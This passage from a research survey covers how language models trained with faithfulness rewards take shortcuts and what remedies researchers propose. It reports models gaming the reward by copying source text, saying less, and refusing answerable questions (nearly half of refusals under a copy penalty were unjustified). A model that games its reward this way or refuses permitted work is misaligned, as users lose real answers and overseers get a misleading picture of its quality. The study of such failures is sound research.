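A KL penalty partly prevented such extreme changes. With a coefficient of 0.04, it kept Qwen3.5-9B's copy share on ASQA close to its starting level, but the answers became shorter and less informative, and refusals more than doubled. Pham and colleagues also tested the trained models on RAGTruth and on three data sets not used in training. Averaged over all five data sets, refusals rose from 5% to 23% for Qwen3.5-9B and from 5% to 44% for its 4-billion-parameter version. The two Llama models instead copied more, with average copy shares rising from 38% to 41% and from 40% to 49%.

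The reason is that the penalty takes no account of how an answer earned its reward. In theory, the best policy under a KL penalty with coefficient *β* gives each answer a probability proportional to

*p*₀(*y*) × exp(*R*(*y*) / *β*),

where *p*₀(*y*) is the answer's probability under the starting model. At *β* = 0.04, an answer with a reward of 0.92 gains a factor of exp(0.06/0.04), or about 4.5, over one with a reward of 0.86. At *β* = 0.4, the factor is only 1.16. In both cases it is the same whether the extra 0.06 came from copying or from better writing. Pham and colleagues conclude that a stronger penalty would shrink the useful gains along with the shortcuts. They report no training runs with other non-zero coefficients, and GRPO rescales rewards within each group, so the formula is only a rough guide to what would happen.

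They also tried penalising copying directly, using the reward *R* − *λc*, where *c* is the answer's copy share and *λ* is the gap *s*_c − *s*_a in the model's own samples. If *c* roughly equals *ρ*, the penalty cancels the second term of the decomposition and leaves *s*_a, so copying no longer raises the reward. For Qwen3.5-9B, *λ* was 0.071.

This penalty reduced copying from 38.8% to 11.8% on ASQA, but the model then refused to answer 64.5% of the questions. A refusal copies nothing and makes no claim about the topic that could be wrong. The average reward was 92.0, so the checker cannot have rejected most of these refusals. Many refusals were also unjustified. Across all models and data sets, an automatic judge found that the passages at least partly answered the question in 47.2% of the refusals by models trained with the copy penalty.

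One such question was about the tax rate on lottery winnings in California. According to the passage, the state does not tax winnings from its own lottery but does tax those from other jurisdictions. Before training, Qwen3.5-4B replied that California does not tax lottery winnings, which overstates the passage. After training with either penalty, it replied that the passages did not contain the answer.

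DPO, which learns from pairs of existing answers, raised Qwen3.5-9B's copy share to 53.4%. Pham and colleagues then trained on pairs that differed by no more than 2 percentage points in copy share and one sentence in length. The copy share still rose, to 44.9%, possibly because the preferred answers stayed closer to the source without matching five words in a row. When Pham and colleagues sorted authored sentences by their similarity to the nearest source sentence, the checker accepted 91.4% of the most similar third and 74.8% of the least similar third.

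### A summariser that hardly copied

An earlier experiment with a support reward and a KL penalty had a better outcome. Roit, Ferret and colleagues (2023), in *Factually Consistent Summarization via Reinforcement Learning with Textual Entailment Feedback*, started with an 11-billion-parameter T5 model trained by likelihood to write the one-sentence summaries in XSum. A second model estimated the probability that the article entails the summary. For a whole summary, the reward was

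(1 − *α*) × log *p*(entailed) − *α* × log(*p*(*y*) / *p*₀(*y*)),

where *p*(*y*) and *p*₀(*y*) are the summary's probabilities under the current model and the starting model. The second term is the KL penalty, and a larger *α* makes it stronger.

Roit and colleagues expected that rewarding entailment alone might produce copied or uninformative summaries. Besides using the penalty, they tracked coverage, density and length, and had three raters judge whether each of 100 summaries was faithful, contained the important information and was concise. The two trained models in the table also differ in how randomly they sampled words.

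| Training | Entailed, by the checker | Faithful, by people | Important information | Concise | Density | Length in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood only | 63.9% | 27.3% | 61.6% | 35.0% | 0.79 | 21.7 |
| Stronger penalty (*α* = 0.2) | 83.2% | 39.0% | 70.6% | 45.3% | 0.91 | 20.1 |
| Weaker penalty (*α* = 0.1) | 94.7% | 56.6% | 78.0% | 61.0% | 0.98 | 17.7 |

A density below 1 means that the summaries contained very few long copied runs, whereas the near-verbatim accounting reply had a density of about 29. Human ratings improved on every question except comprehensibility, which was already near its maximum. But the checker was much more lenient than the raters, which limits what the model could learn from it. One summary called Kevin O'Malley the Irish ambassador, although the article didn't give his job. He had held a post of that kind, and Roit and colleagues suspect that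 the checker accepts such details because it learned them in training.

The model learned to say less. Roit and colleagues examined 60 summaries for which the checker's verdict had changed during training, in most cases from unsupported to supported. The model had dropped a detail in 27 of them and replaced one with something vaguer in 13. For example, it changed a statement that two astronauts had "landed in Florida" to one that they had "returned to Earth". Readers may welcome this in a one-sentence summary, but it becomes a fault when the model leaves out too much. This happened when Roit and colleagues trained a 220-million-parameter T5 with the settings they used for larger models, and its summaries shrank to about half the length of the references.

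The amount of copying before training may explain much of the difference from Pham and colleagues' results. The XSum summariser rarely copied before training, so its KL penalty discouraged long copies. Qwen3.5-9B already had a copy share of 38.8%, and the penalty does not discourage copying that is already likely under the starting model. Roit and colleagues' results on Reddit posts fit this explanation. The starting model there copied more, with a density of 3.86, and training raised this only to 4.14. But the two experiments also used different tasks, models and algorithms, and Pham and colleagues' Llama models copied more despite their penalty.

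Another benefit of XSum is that each summary is one sentence, so the score applies to that sentence alone. In a longer answer, GRPO gives every sentence the same advantage, even when some are good and others are bad.

### One score for every sentence

Suppose GRPO compares two answers, each with three sentences. In the first, all three sentences pass the checker, but one is copied. In the second, the model wrote all three itself, and two pass. The rewards are 1 and 2/3, so the advantages are about +1 and −1. Training therefore makes the copied sentence more likely and the two supported sentences that the model wrote in the second answer less likely.

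To see how often this happens, Pham and colleagues calculated GRPO's advantages for about 150,000 sentences from the untrained models' answers. They call a sentence grounded if the model wrote it rather than copied it, it isn't vacuous and the source supports it. Among sentences with a nonzero advantage, GRPO would reinforce 75.5% of grounded sentences, 72.0% of copied ones and 58.8% of vacuous ones, so it hardly distinguishes grounded sentences from copied ones.

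Overall, GRPO reinforces copied sentences more often than authored ones, although these figures could suggest that it slightly favours good writing. The counts imply that it reinforces about 61% of all authored sentences, compared with 72% of copied ones. The authored rate is lower because attempts at grounded sentences sometimes produce unsupported ones, and GRPO reinforces only 20.7% of those. Copying is therefore safer for a model that can't reliably predict which of its own sentences will pass.

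### Crediting only authored sentences

Pham and colleagues' remedy, Authored-Sentence Credit (ASC), replaces the single reward with a credit for each sentence. A sentence must pass three tests to earn any credit:

- Copying: less than half of its words lie in verbatim matches of at least five words with the source.
- Vacuity: the checker does not accept it when given only the question.
- Support: the checker gives it a probability *p* above 0.5 when given the source.

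A sentence that passes earns

credit = 1 − ln *p* / ln 0.5.

The reward is 0.26 at *p* = 0.6, 0.85 at *p* = 0.9 and 1 at *p* = 1, so it is higher for sentences that the checker is more confident about. Every other sentence gets 0.

ASC then compares sentences instead of answers. It pools the sentences from all the answers to a question and applies GRPO's advantage formula to their credits. In the example with two answers, if the checker assigns full confidence to every sentence it accepts, four of the six sentences get a credit of 1, while the copied sentence and the unsupported one get 0. The mean is 0.67 and the standard deviation is 0.47, so the four good sentences get an advantage of about +0.7, whichever answer they came from, and the other two get about −1.4.

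A sentence that fails a test always has the lowest advantage in its pool, and this advantage is negative if any sentence in the pool earned credit. ASC therefore never directly reinforces a sentence that it classes as copied, vacuous or unsupported. However, the copying test only matches strings, so a model could pass it by changing a few words in a copied sentence.

Pham and colleagues found little sign of this. After ASC training, 9.2% of authored sentences had a copy share just below the limit, compared with 11.3% before. Sentences nearly identical to a source sentence became rarer in 17 of 20 combinations of model and data set. ASC reduced verbatim copying, but the typical authored sentence stayed as close to the source's wording as before.

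### Results across models and data sets

The 20 combinations come from four models and five data sets. Each trained model answered the same questions as its starting model, and Gemma-4-31B, which was not used in training, judged whether the source supported each authored sentence. A separate checker counted supported authored sentences. The table shows averages over the five data sets for Qwen3.5-9B. The "sentence reward" compares sentences as ASC does, but gives 1 to every sentence the checker accepts, including copied and vacuous ones.

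| Training | Errors in authored sentences | Supported authored sentences per answer | Copy share | Words | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.7% | 2.17 | 28.1% | 97 | 4.9% |
| GRPO with KL penalty | 3.9% | 2.03 | 27.2% | 83 | 23.3% |
| GRPO with copy penalty | 0.9% | 1.22 | 6.2% | 29 | 79.7% |
| Sentence reward | 3.1% | 2.16 | 30.9% | 92 | 11.8% |
| ASC | 2.9% | 3.04 | 22.2% | 109 | 0.2% |

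ASC lowered the error rate of authored sentences and increased the number of supported ones in all 20 combinations. The median reduction in the error rate was 38%, and the median increase in supported sentences was 46%. The drop in the error rate was statistically significant in 14 combinations. Copying, vacuous sentences and refusals became less common in every combination.

ASC did not always have the lowest error rate. For Qwen3.5-4B, ordinary GRPO with a KL penalty reduced errors to 3.1%, compared with 5.4% for ASC, but the model it produced refused 44% of the questions. Pham and colleagues therefore exclude a method from the comparison on any data set where it took a shortcut. They count as a shortcut any increase of more than 3 percentage points in copying, vacuous sentences or refusals, or a fall of more than 15% in length. The three alternatives to ASC took a shortcut in 55 of 60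 cases. A simpler comparison without these limits also favours ASC. In 19 of the 20 combinations, no alternative had both a lower error rate than ASC and at least as many supported authored sentences.

Pham and colleagues also removed parts of ASC to see what each contributed to Qwen3.5-9B's results. Without the copying test, the average copy share rose to 33.3%, above the level before training. Without the vacuity test, vacuous sentences became more common and the error rate on ExpertQA, one of the data sets not used in training, doubled from 3.7% to 7.5%. To remove the comparison between sentences, they kept ASC's credits but gave each answer a single advantage. The copy share was then 25.1%, still below the starting level, but error rates rose on four of the five data sets. The sentence reward, which used the comparison without the copying test, led to more copying than before training.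 In this model, the copying test therefore did more than the comparison to prevent copying, and the comparison mainly improved reliability.

For each of 250 questions, two graduate students checked one authored sentence from the original Llama-3.1-8B and one from the ASC version, without knowing which method had produced each. They found 33.2% of the original model's sentences unsupported and 24.8% of the ASC model's, a reduction of about a quarter. Gemma's judgements imply a 38% reduction for the same model and data set, so the automatic results may overstate the benefit.

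The gains were smaller when judges compared whole answers. Gemma preferred ASC's answer to the original model's 51.0% of the time, counting a tie as half, and Mistral-Small-3.2 preferred it 49.1% of the time. Neither judge preferred any other method to the original model, and the copy penalty scored 34.8% and 30.8%. The human annotators preferred ASC in 22 of 75 pairs and the original model in 12, with ties in the rest, a difference that could easily be due to chance (*p* ≈ 0.12 on a sign test). There is stronger evidence that they preferred ASC to GRPO with a KL penalty (28 to 14, *p* ≈ 0.04). ASC seems to make the model's own sentences more reliable without making the whole answer worse, but there is little evidence that readers would find the answer better.

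No independent replication of these results is known. Pham and colleagues trained ASC two or three times on the Qwen models and once on each Llama model, and every run reduced errors on every data set. They ran each alternative method only once per model, so the sizes of the differences between methods are uncertain. No model they tested had more than 9 billion parameters.

### What the remedy leaves out

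ASC almost eliminates refusals, including justified ones. A refusal earns no credit if the checker finds it vacuous or unsupported, so the model learns to attempt an answer even when the passages don't contain one. The automatic judge found that the passages lacked the answer in 85.4% of the original models' refusals. ASC answered most of these questions, but the judge usually preferred the original refusal, and ASC won only 32.3% of 181 comparisons. Pham and colleagues suggest combining ASC with training that rewards justified refusals.

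ASC also has no test of relevance. The vacuity test requires a sentence to add information beyond what is in the question, but that information doesn't have to answer the question. In the California example, the ASC model correctly described the state's tax rules and the federal withholding rates. It then explained that jackpot winners can choose between a single payment and an annuity, which the user had not asked about. A sentence like this can earn full credit under ASC if it is supported and in the model's own words.

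A reward for factual accuracy can have the same weakness. In *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) trained models using a program that checks claims against web search results rather than a supplied source. In an early experiment, they asked a model who Leon Wildes was. It replied that he was an immigration attorney, said details of his work were not readily available, and then listed many correct facts about immigration law. Chen and colleagues point out that a model could score very highly on accuracy and detail by answering every question with the same Wikipedia article.

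Their final reward therefore has three parts: the share of claims that are correct, a smaller bonus for the number of correct claims, and a bonus if a judge model prefers the answer to one from a reference model. The judge sees the question, so an irrelevant answer can lose that last bonus. Across six data sets, the trained model's hallucination rate fell by an average of 23.1 percentage points, and its answers contained 23% more correct facts. Judges found these answers at least as helpful as the starting model's. Adding a similar comparison to ASC could help with the annuity problem, but Pham and colleagues used whole-answer judgements only to evaluate their models.

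## Whether faithfulness gains come only from copying

A model can become more faithful by rewording its source more accurately or by rewording it less. Both changes reduce hallucination, so researchers can't tell from a faithfulness score alone which one occurred. Pham and colleagues avoided this problem in their test of sentence-level credit by counting errors only in sentences the model had written itself. Most other researchers have scored whole summaries or replies, so they need another way to work out how much of an improvement comes from copying.

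### Faithfulness across summarisation systems

In *FEQA*, Durmus, He and Diab compared five summarisers on two collections of news articles. Models trained on CNN/DailyMail (CNN/DM), where the references are bullet points, mostly copy or shorten article sentences. Models trained on XSum use far more new wording. The researchers left out every output sentence that exactly matched all or part of an article sentence, because they expected such sentences to be faithful. They took 200 meaningful sentences per model from the rest and asked annotators whether the article supported them. The table gives the average share of annotators who said yes, and the share of three-word sequences that don't occur in the article.

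| System | Training data | Faithful | New three-word sequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pointer-generator | CNN/DM | 70.1% | 13.4% |
| FastRL | CNN/DM | 68.3% | 49.7% |
| BottomUp | CNN/DM | 64.2% | 42.4% |
| BERTSUM | CNN/DM | 95.0% | 39.2% |
| Pointer-generator | XSum | 40.3% | 97.1% |
| TConv | XSum | 39.0% | 98.8% |
| BERTSUM | XSum | 60.5% | 97.6% |

Durmus and colleagues concluded that summarisation models face a trade-off between abstractiveness and faithfulness. Models trained on XSum reworded far more than those trained on CNN/DM and were much less faithful. But most of XSum's reference summaries contain unsupported content, as Maynez and colleagues found, so a model trained on them learns to add details as well as to reword.

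Among the CNN/DM models, the link between copying and faithfulness disappears. BERTSUM, which encodes the article with a pretrained network, produced new three-word sequences about three times as often as See and colleagues' pointer-generator, yet its sentences were much more faithful. ROUGE-L overlap with the article correlated at only 0.13 with human judgements of faithfulness for the CNN/DM sentences, and not significantly for the XSum sentences.

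Copied fragments can also combine into a false statement. One article reported that the world's oldest person had died a few weeks after her 117th birthday, and that she was born on 5 March 1898. BottomUp joined two fragments into a sentence that used only words from the article but gave her birth date as the date of her death.

### Changing how much one model rewords

Systems that copy more tend to be more faithful, but they also differ in design, pretraining and training data, so this correlation doesn't establish what would happen if one of them copied less. Dreyer, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Tradeoff Between Abstractiveness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, tested this by varying how much a single trained model copied during generation.

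Their method multiplies the probability of a summary by a discount for each copied fragment *f*:

discount = 2^(−|*f*|² / *h*²),

where |*f*| is the fragment's length in words and *h* sets the strength of the penalty. With *h* = 2, a copied run of two words halves the summary's score, a run of four divides it by 16, and a run of eight divides it by 65,536. With *h* = 4, a run of eight only divides it by 16. Using the inverse of the discount rewards copying instead.

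Dreyer and colleagues measured abstractiveness as 1 minus the harmonic mean of five overlap scores: the shares of the summary's one-, two-, three- and four-word sequences that also occur in the article, and the LCS share. A verbatim copy therefore scores 0. They tested 17 combinations of a BART model and a penalty or reward, using models trained on different data. For each combination, crowdworkers judged one sentence from each of 600 summaries, 10,200 in all. The table shows the results for two of the models.

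| Training data | Setting | Abstractiveness | Faithful sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNN/DM | Reward for copying | 9.7% | 94.8% |
| CNN/DM | None | 17.6% | 91.2% |
| CNN/DM | Penalty, *h* = 4 | 43.5% | 87.0% |
| CNN/DM | Penalty, *h* = 2 | 70.8% | 76.7% |
| XSum | Strong reward for copying | 55.8% | 53.7% |
| XSum | None | 80.8% | 45.3% |
| XSum | Penalty, *h* = 2 | 88.3% | 40.7% |

More rewording made both models less faithful. Part of the decline could come from errors caused by forcing a model away from its most probable words. This can't be the whole explanation, because rewarding copying also moved the XSum model away from its most probable words, yet its faithfulness rose.

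Moderate rewording caused a fairly small drop in faithfulness. On the full CNN/DM test set, the weaker penalty reduced density from 15.4 to 4.6 and left ROUGE-L almost unchanged, while faithfulness in the human sample fell by about four points. Raters who compared the summaries for informativeness and coherence preferred the reworded versions on CNN/DM but the ordinary ones on XSum.

The models also differed greatly in faithfulness at the same level of abstractiveness. Dreyer and colleagues fitted a straight line to each model's results to estimate its faithfulness at 50% abstractiveness. The CNN/DM model scored 84.4% and the XSum model 56.7%, although the XSum line had to extend slightly beyond the data. Two models trained on Multi-News, a dataset of multi-article summaries, show one possible reason for such differences. The model given the first 800 words of each group of articles scored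 68.9%, while the one given only 500 scored 64.4%. Truncating the articles removes passages that the human summaries rely on, so the model learns to write things its input doesn't support.

Different systems trained on the same data can differ even more in faithfulness. On CNN/DM, BART, BottomUp and FastRL had abstractiveness scores between 16.8% and 18.9%, but their faithfulness scores were 91.2%, 67.3% and 81.5% respectively. Since these systems copy about equally, copying can't explain the 24-point gap between BART and BottomUp.

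Copying does explain the pointer-generator's result. The model was the most faithful of the five systems that Dreyer and colleagues compared, at 92.5%, and its abstractiveness was just 5.5%. *FEQA* reports that about 70% of the model's sentences were exact copies of an article sentence or part of one. The sentences it reworded were much less reliable, with only 70% of them faithful. If all the copies were faithful, the total would be about 91%, close to what Dreyer and colleagues measured.

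Dreyer and colleagues proposed a combined score, (2*F* + *A*)/3, where *F* is faithfulness and *A* is abstractiveness. This score still favours copying. A program that recited a sentence from the article would score (2 × 100 + 0)/3, or 66.7, while the best of the five systems scored 66.4 on CNN/DM. Any average of this kind depends on a judgement about how many points of abstractiveness are worth one point of faithfulness.

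### Comparing systems that copy equally

Ladhak, Durmus and colleagues (2021), in *Faithful or Extractive?*, avoid choosing such a weight. They compare each system with a control that copies the same amount and was not designed to be faithful. If *C*(*c*) is the faithfulness of a control with coverage *c*, then

effective faithfulness = *F* − *C*(*c*),

where *F* and *c* are the tested system's own faithfulness and coverage. A method gets credit only for the part of its score above the control curve.

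To draw the curve, they sorted training examples into quarters by the coverage of the reference summary and fine-tuned a separate BART model on each quarter as a control. They trained a baseline model on all the examples. In Gigaword, one of their data sets, the task is to write a headline from the first sentence of a news article. Three crowdworkers judged the faithfulness of each model's output on 200 articles. From the most abstractive quarter to the most extractive, the controls had coverages of 50.25, 60.57, 73.64 and 86.94, and faithfulness scores of 71.83, 79.50, 86.67 and 89.17.

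Loss Truncation, an existing method for improving faithfulness, removes training examples that the model finds especially hard to predict. Its faithfulness on Gigaword was 87.17, compared with 83.33 for the baseline. Its coverage of 79.55 lies between those of the third and fourth controls, 5.91/13.30 or 44% of the way along. Joining the two points with a straight line gives

*C*(79.55) = 86.67 + 0.44 × (89.17 − 86.67) = 87.8.

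Loss Truncation therefore scored 3.8 points above the baseline but 0.6 points below the curve. The last two columns of this table show the same calculation for the other systems. DAE trains a model only on the words of each reference that an automatic checker marks as supported.

| System | Coverage | Faithfulness | Control curve | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 76.12 | 83.33 | 87.1 | −3.8 |
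| Loss Truncation | 79.55 | 87.17 | 87.8 | −0.6 |
| DAE | 78.23 | 86.33 | 87.5 | −1.2 |
| Selector | 64.58 | 84.17 | 81.7 | +2.5 |
| Selector, stricter setting | 79.92 | 88.00 | 87.9 | +0.1 |

The other data set, WikiHow, pairs paragraphs from how-to articles with one-sentence summaries. Loss Truncation was again below the curve there, by about 0.9 points, while DAE was about 0.3 above it. These figures assume that Ladhak and colleagues accidentally swapped the coverage and faithfulness columns for the WikiHow controls, because their other tables show the values the other way round.

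Ladhak and colleagues conclude that the published methods improved faithfulness mainly by copying more, but their Gigaword results don't support this. The curve rises by only 0.6 points between the coverage of the baseline and that of Loss Truncation, so extra copying accounts for about a sixth of the 3.8-point gain. The baseline was well below the curve, and most of the gain came from closing that gap. The test does show that neither method consistently did better than training on a well-chosen quarter of the data. Even that result is uncertain for gaps this small, because with 200 articles each faithfulness score has a standard error of roughly 1.5 to 2.5 points.

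Ladhak and colleagues' own method, the selector, chooses among summaries written by the four control models. A classifier trained on the human judgements estimates whether the article supports each summary, and the selector picks the most abstractive one that passes. In one example, an article on inflammatory bowel disease recommended eight glasses of water a day and, after severe diarrhoea, drinks that replace electrolytes. The baseline summary recommended plenty of water, while the selector's choice recommended plenty of "fluids", a word not in the article that also covers the electrolyte drinks.

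On both data sets, the selector copied less than the baseline and had slightly higher faithfulness. Its faithfulness was above the curve by 2.5 points on Gigaword and about 1.2 on WikiHow. There may be room for much larger gains. When Ladhak and colleagues used the human judgements to choose among the four headlines for each Gigaword article, faithfulness reached 98.00 with a coverage of 63.55. That figure is somewhat inflated, because they used the same judgements to choose the headlines and to score them, but it suggests that a faithful rewording was available for most articles.

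The controls differ in more than how much they copy. References with low coverage probably contain more unsupported details, so the model trained on them may learn to hallucinate as well as to reword. This would lower the left end of the curve, which the selector could then beat more easily. Matching systems by coverage also ignores the length of copied runs, which density would capture. Dreyer and colleagues' penalty avoids the difference in training data because it varies the copying of a single model.

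### Decoding for faithfulness

The decoding method also affects both faithfulness and copying. *Faithfulness-Aware Decoding Strategies for Abstractive Summarization* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2023) compared beam search, greedy decoding and nucleus sampling with the same BART model. On CNN/DM, beam search scored 84.2 for faithfulness with the FactCC classifier, greedy decoding 69.6 and nucleus sampling 54.1. On XSum, all three scored between 21 and 24. Yang and colleagues' dialogue model copied far more with beam search than with nucleus sampling, so copying may explain some of beam search's advantage on CNN/DM.

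Wan and colleagues added two ways of making the output more faithful. One generates ten candidates by beam search and picks the best according to a combination of faithfulness metrics. The other, called lookahead, completes the summary for each possible next word and chooses the word with the highest

log *P*(summary so far) + *w* × *h*(completed summary, article),

where *h* is a faithfulness score and *w* its weight. In their illustration, the model's favourite next word is "World", but a summary continuing with it would be false. Lookahead picks "British" instead, which leads to a faithful summary.

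Both methods significantly improved faithfulness, according to four automatic metrics and human raters. However, Wan and colleagues used BERTScore precision against the article for *h*, and that score is highest for a verbatim copy. Lookahead can therefore raise *h* by avoiding a false statement, as in the example, or by steering the model towards the article's wording. The improvement in faithfulness doesn't show how much each of these effects contributed.

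### Control codes in dialogue

A dialogue model can also become more faithful by leaving out personal remarks. *Increasing Faithfulness in Knowledge-Grounded Dialogue with Controllable Features* (Rashkin, Reitter and colleagues, 2021) reports that 44% of the human replies in the Wizard of Wikipedia training data contain first-person pronouns. A classifier judged that the source entailed only 23% of the replies. The researchers kept all the replies and labelled each with control codes, the same kind of token that Dziri and colleagues used in CTRL.

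The codes describe three properties of a reply. "Objective voice" means that the reply contains no first-person singular pronouns. Lexical precision is the share of the reply's words that occur in the source (the precision half of knowledge F1), grouped into high, medium and low thirds. The entailment code records whether the classifier labels the reply as entailed. During training, the codes describe the human reply. When the model generates a reply, the researchers always request one that is objective, high-precision and entailed.

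They also tried the codes separately. The table shows the results for T5 on conversations about familiar topics.

| Codes used | Lexical precision | Entailed, by the classifier | No first person |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.9% | 44.4% | 49.8% |
| Objective voice | 70.7% | 65.1% | 99.4% |
| High lexical precision | 76.1% | 60.7% | 63.3% |
| Entailed | 77.7% | 80.0% | 80.3% |
| All three | 84.2% | 89.4% | 99.9% |

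Every code increased overlap with the source, even those that weren't meant to. But overlap alone doesn't determine entailment. The lexical precision and entailment codes produced nearly the same overlap, but their rates of entailed replies differed by 19 points. The objective-voice code gave more entailed replies than the lexical precision code despite less overlap. Removing claims such as "I love spaghetti" makes a reply more faithful without any further copying. The classifier used to measure entailment in these comparisons also supplied the entailment codes, so the results are probably biased towards the model trained with those codes.

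Human raters confirmed that the combined codes improved faithfulness. They scored 100 replies from each model on a scale of 1 to 5. With the codes, average faithfulness rose from 3.66 to 4.64 and objectivity from 2.82 to 4.53, while relevance to the conversation fell from 4.84 to 4.66. One of the published examples shows how this small drop in relevance happens. A user said they had a tough time growing up as a redhead. The model with all three codes replied that red hair occurs naturally in 1–2% of the human population, which is the source sentence without its bracketed synonym.

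Rashkin and colleagues also had the model generate up to ten replies until one met all three conditions. Combined with the codes, this resampling gave a relevance of 4.82, almost the original level, and a faithfulness of 4.42. Most of the gain in faithfulness therefore didn't require a loss of relevance, though the ratings don't measure how much the replies reworded the source.

Across all the rated replies, lexical precision correlated at 0.83 with human judgements of faithfulness and at 0.05 with judgements of relevance. The faithfulness correlation is far higher than the one in *FEQA*, probably because the dialogue replies ranged from pure chat to nearly exact copies, whereas *FEQA* had removed the exact copies. Word overlap easily separates a personal anecdote from a recited fact, but it is much less useful for telling an accurate paraphrase from an inaccurate one.

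### Subtracting hallucination from a model's weights

Daheim, Dziri and colleagues (2023), in *Elastic Weight Removal for Faithful and Abstractive Dialogue Generation*, tried to make models more faithful by directly changing their weights, the numbers that a network adjusts during training. They fine-tuned Flan-T5, a version of T5 trained to follow instructions, on Wizard of Wikipedia. Call its weights *θ*₀. They then trained a copy of this model further on human replies that annotators had marked as hallucinated. If this "anti-expert" has weights *θ*₁, the difference

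*τ*₁ = *θ*₁ − *θ*₀

is the change that made the model hallucinate more. An older method, task arithmetic, subtracts a multiple of *τ*₁ from *θ*₀ to push the model in the opposite direction. It uses the same multiple for every weight, although some weights probably affect hallucination more than others.

Elastic Weight Removal (EWR) estimates the importance of each weight with the Fisher information, which averages the squared gradient of the log-probability of the replies. A weight has a high value if a small change to it would greatly alter the model's predictions. The new value of each weight is

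*θ*′ = (*a* *θ*₀ − *b* *τ*₁) / (*a* + *b*),

where *a* is the weight's importance for ordinary dialogue and *b* its importance for hallucination, each scaled by a constant that the researchers choose. Suppose a weight equals 0.50 and training on hallucinations raised it by 0.10. If *a* is nine times *b*, its new value is (4.50 − 0.10)/10, or 0.44. If *b* is nine times *a*, its new value is (0.50 − 0.90)/10, or −0.04. Weights that matter mainly for ordinary dialogue therefore change little.

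The table compares methods on the smaller of two Flan-T5 models, which has 250 million parameters. CaPE subtracts the anti-expert and adds a model trained on faithful replies, treating all weights equally. Quark repeatedly samples the model's own replies, labels them by quality and trains the model on the replies together with their labels.

| Method | Hallucination rate, by a classifier | Density | Knowledge F1 |
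|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 24.3% | 12.4 | 78.6 |
| Task arithmetic | 19.4% | 11.1 | 74.4 |
| EWR | 18.1% | 13.5 | 80.8 |
| CaPE | 13.2% | 11.2 | 75.9 |
| Control codes | 10.3% | 13.9 | 82.3 |
| Quark | 7.9% | 18.6 | 90.2 |
| Control codes and EWR | 5.7% | 16.3 | 87.7 |

Daheim and colleagues plotted hallucination against LCS share and found a clear trend for more faithful methods to copy more. But CaPE cut the hallucination rate by nearly half while slightly reducing density and knowledge F1. With a model three times the size, it also reduced hallucination from 26.7% to 13.0% and density from 12.3 to 11.3. This is probably because, as with the objective-voice code, a model can simply omit personal claims. On DSTC9, a set of customer-service conversations, every method that reduced hallucination increased density.

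To counter the extra copying, the researchers trained an "abstractiveness expert" on replies that use many words from the source but only in short runs. They chose these from the third of replies with the lowest density, keeping those with high coverage. Adding this expert's change in weights, *τ*₂, gives

*θ*′ = (*a* *θ*₀ − *b* *τ*₁ + *c* *τ*₂) / (*a* + *b* + *c*),

where *c* is the weight's importance for the abstractive replies. As the researchers varied the scale of *c*, they found a range in which the model was both more faithful and more abstractive than the fine-tuned model, according to the automatic measures.

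The human evidence is weaker. Three annotators rated replies to 218 conversations. They judged 75.1% of replies fully supported with both experts, compared with 72.3% after fine-tuning alone, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. They rated about 25% of replies as real paraphrases, up from 19%. With control codes and EWR but no abstractiveness expert, 96.8% of replies were fully supported and only about 8% were paraphrases.

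On DSTC9, the two experts significantly raised support, from 89.7% to 94.7%, but paraphrasing fell from about 71% to 49%. Human replies in that data set often end with a follow-up question unrelated to the source. Such questions reduce density without paraphrasing, so the low-density replies may have been poor examples of abstractive writing. Replies also became less cooperative on both data sets, including with the abstractiveness expert. The evidence for Yang and colleagues' contrastive training covers copying but not support.

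### Planning a reply before writing it

Chawla, Rashkin and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating Content Planning for Navigating Trade-offs in Knowledge-Grounded Dialogue*, studied a related trade-off between support from the source and fit with the conversation. They estimated support with an entailment model, and fit, which they call specificity, with the probability that a separate dialogue model gave to the reply as the next turn.

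Chawla and colleagues first showed that support and specificity scores can each easily rise without the other. They randomly deleted words from the input to a T5 model trained on Wizard of Wikipedia. Deleting words from the conversation history raised support and lowered specificity, while deleting words from the source did the reverse. The model's weights stayed the same throughout, so a higher support score may only mean that a model's output depends less on what the user said, not that the model has become better at using its source.

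They then tested whether planning could improve both scores. Their model first writes a plan, which may list keywords or properties such as how close the reply should stay to the source and whether it should ask a question. In one version, a separate editor revises the plan before the model writes the reply. The editor learns from the plans of training replies in the top and bottom 30% for support and specificity combined.

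Plans that used the automatic metrics in training scored better on those metrics, but people preferred replies from plans that didn't use them. Chawla and colleagues suggest that the metric-based plans had overfitted to the scores. A method that appears to improve both faithfulness and fit may therefore have learned only to satisfy two imperfect measures.

### Larger and newer models

*Breaking the Trade-Off Between Faithfulness and Expressiveness for Large Language Models* (2025) still reports such a trade-off. In its pilot tests, models tended to copy the supplied knowledge instead of working it into the reply. This lowered their scores for expressiveness, which covers coherence with the conversation, natural use of the source and varied language. The trade-off was sharper in smaller models.

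*BLooP* (2026) introduces a decoding method for summarisation that makes the output more faithful and less abstractive. Of the words that appear in the human summary but not in the article, a Llama model produced 4.0% on CNN/DM without the method and 2.0% with it. Among the model's own new words, meaning those not in the article, the share that matched the human summary hardly changed, from 4.8% to 4.9%. For new word pairs, it rose from 3.2% to 3.6%. *BLooP* takes this as a sign of selective copying and argues that the gain in faithfulness justifies the loss of abstractiveness, since human raters found the summaries just as readable.

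That argument is reasonable for someone who wants accurate summaries and doesn't mind copied wording. Ladhak and colleagues point out that a developer who cares only about faithfulness can build a more extractive system. But the argument doesn't settle whether the new method is more faithful than an ordinary Llama summary that copies just as much.

No known study from 2025 or 2026 repeats the matched comparison on current models. Fine-tuning four versions of a very large model would be expensive, but researchers could draw the curve in other ways. Dreyer and colleagues' penalty needs no retraining and works with any model whose word probabilities are accessible. For other models, researchers could vary the instructions about wording, measure how much each set of answers copies from the source, and have people judge whether the source supports the answers.

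## Training models to copy in order to reduce hallucination

Some researchers train models to copy more because they think copying is a good way to keep output faithful to its source. Long, Wu and colleagues (2025) make the fullest case for this approach in *Copy-Paste to Mitigate Large Language Model Hallucinations*. They argue that each rewording of a source can change its meaning, and that quoting avoids this risk. One of Pham and colleagues' models generated the claim that California does not tax lottery winnings, which lost a distinction between the state's own lottery and others that quoting the passage would have kept.

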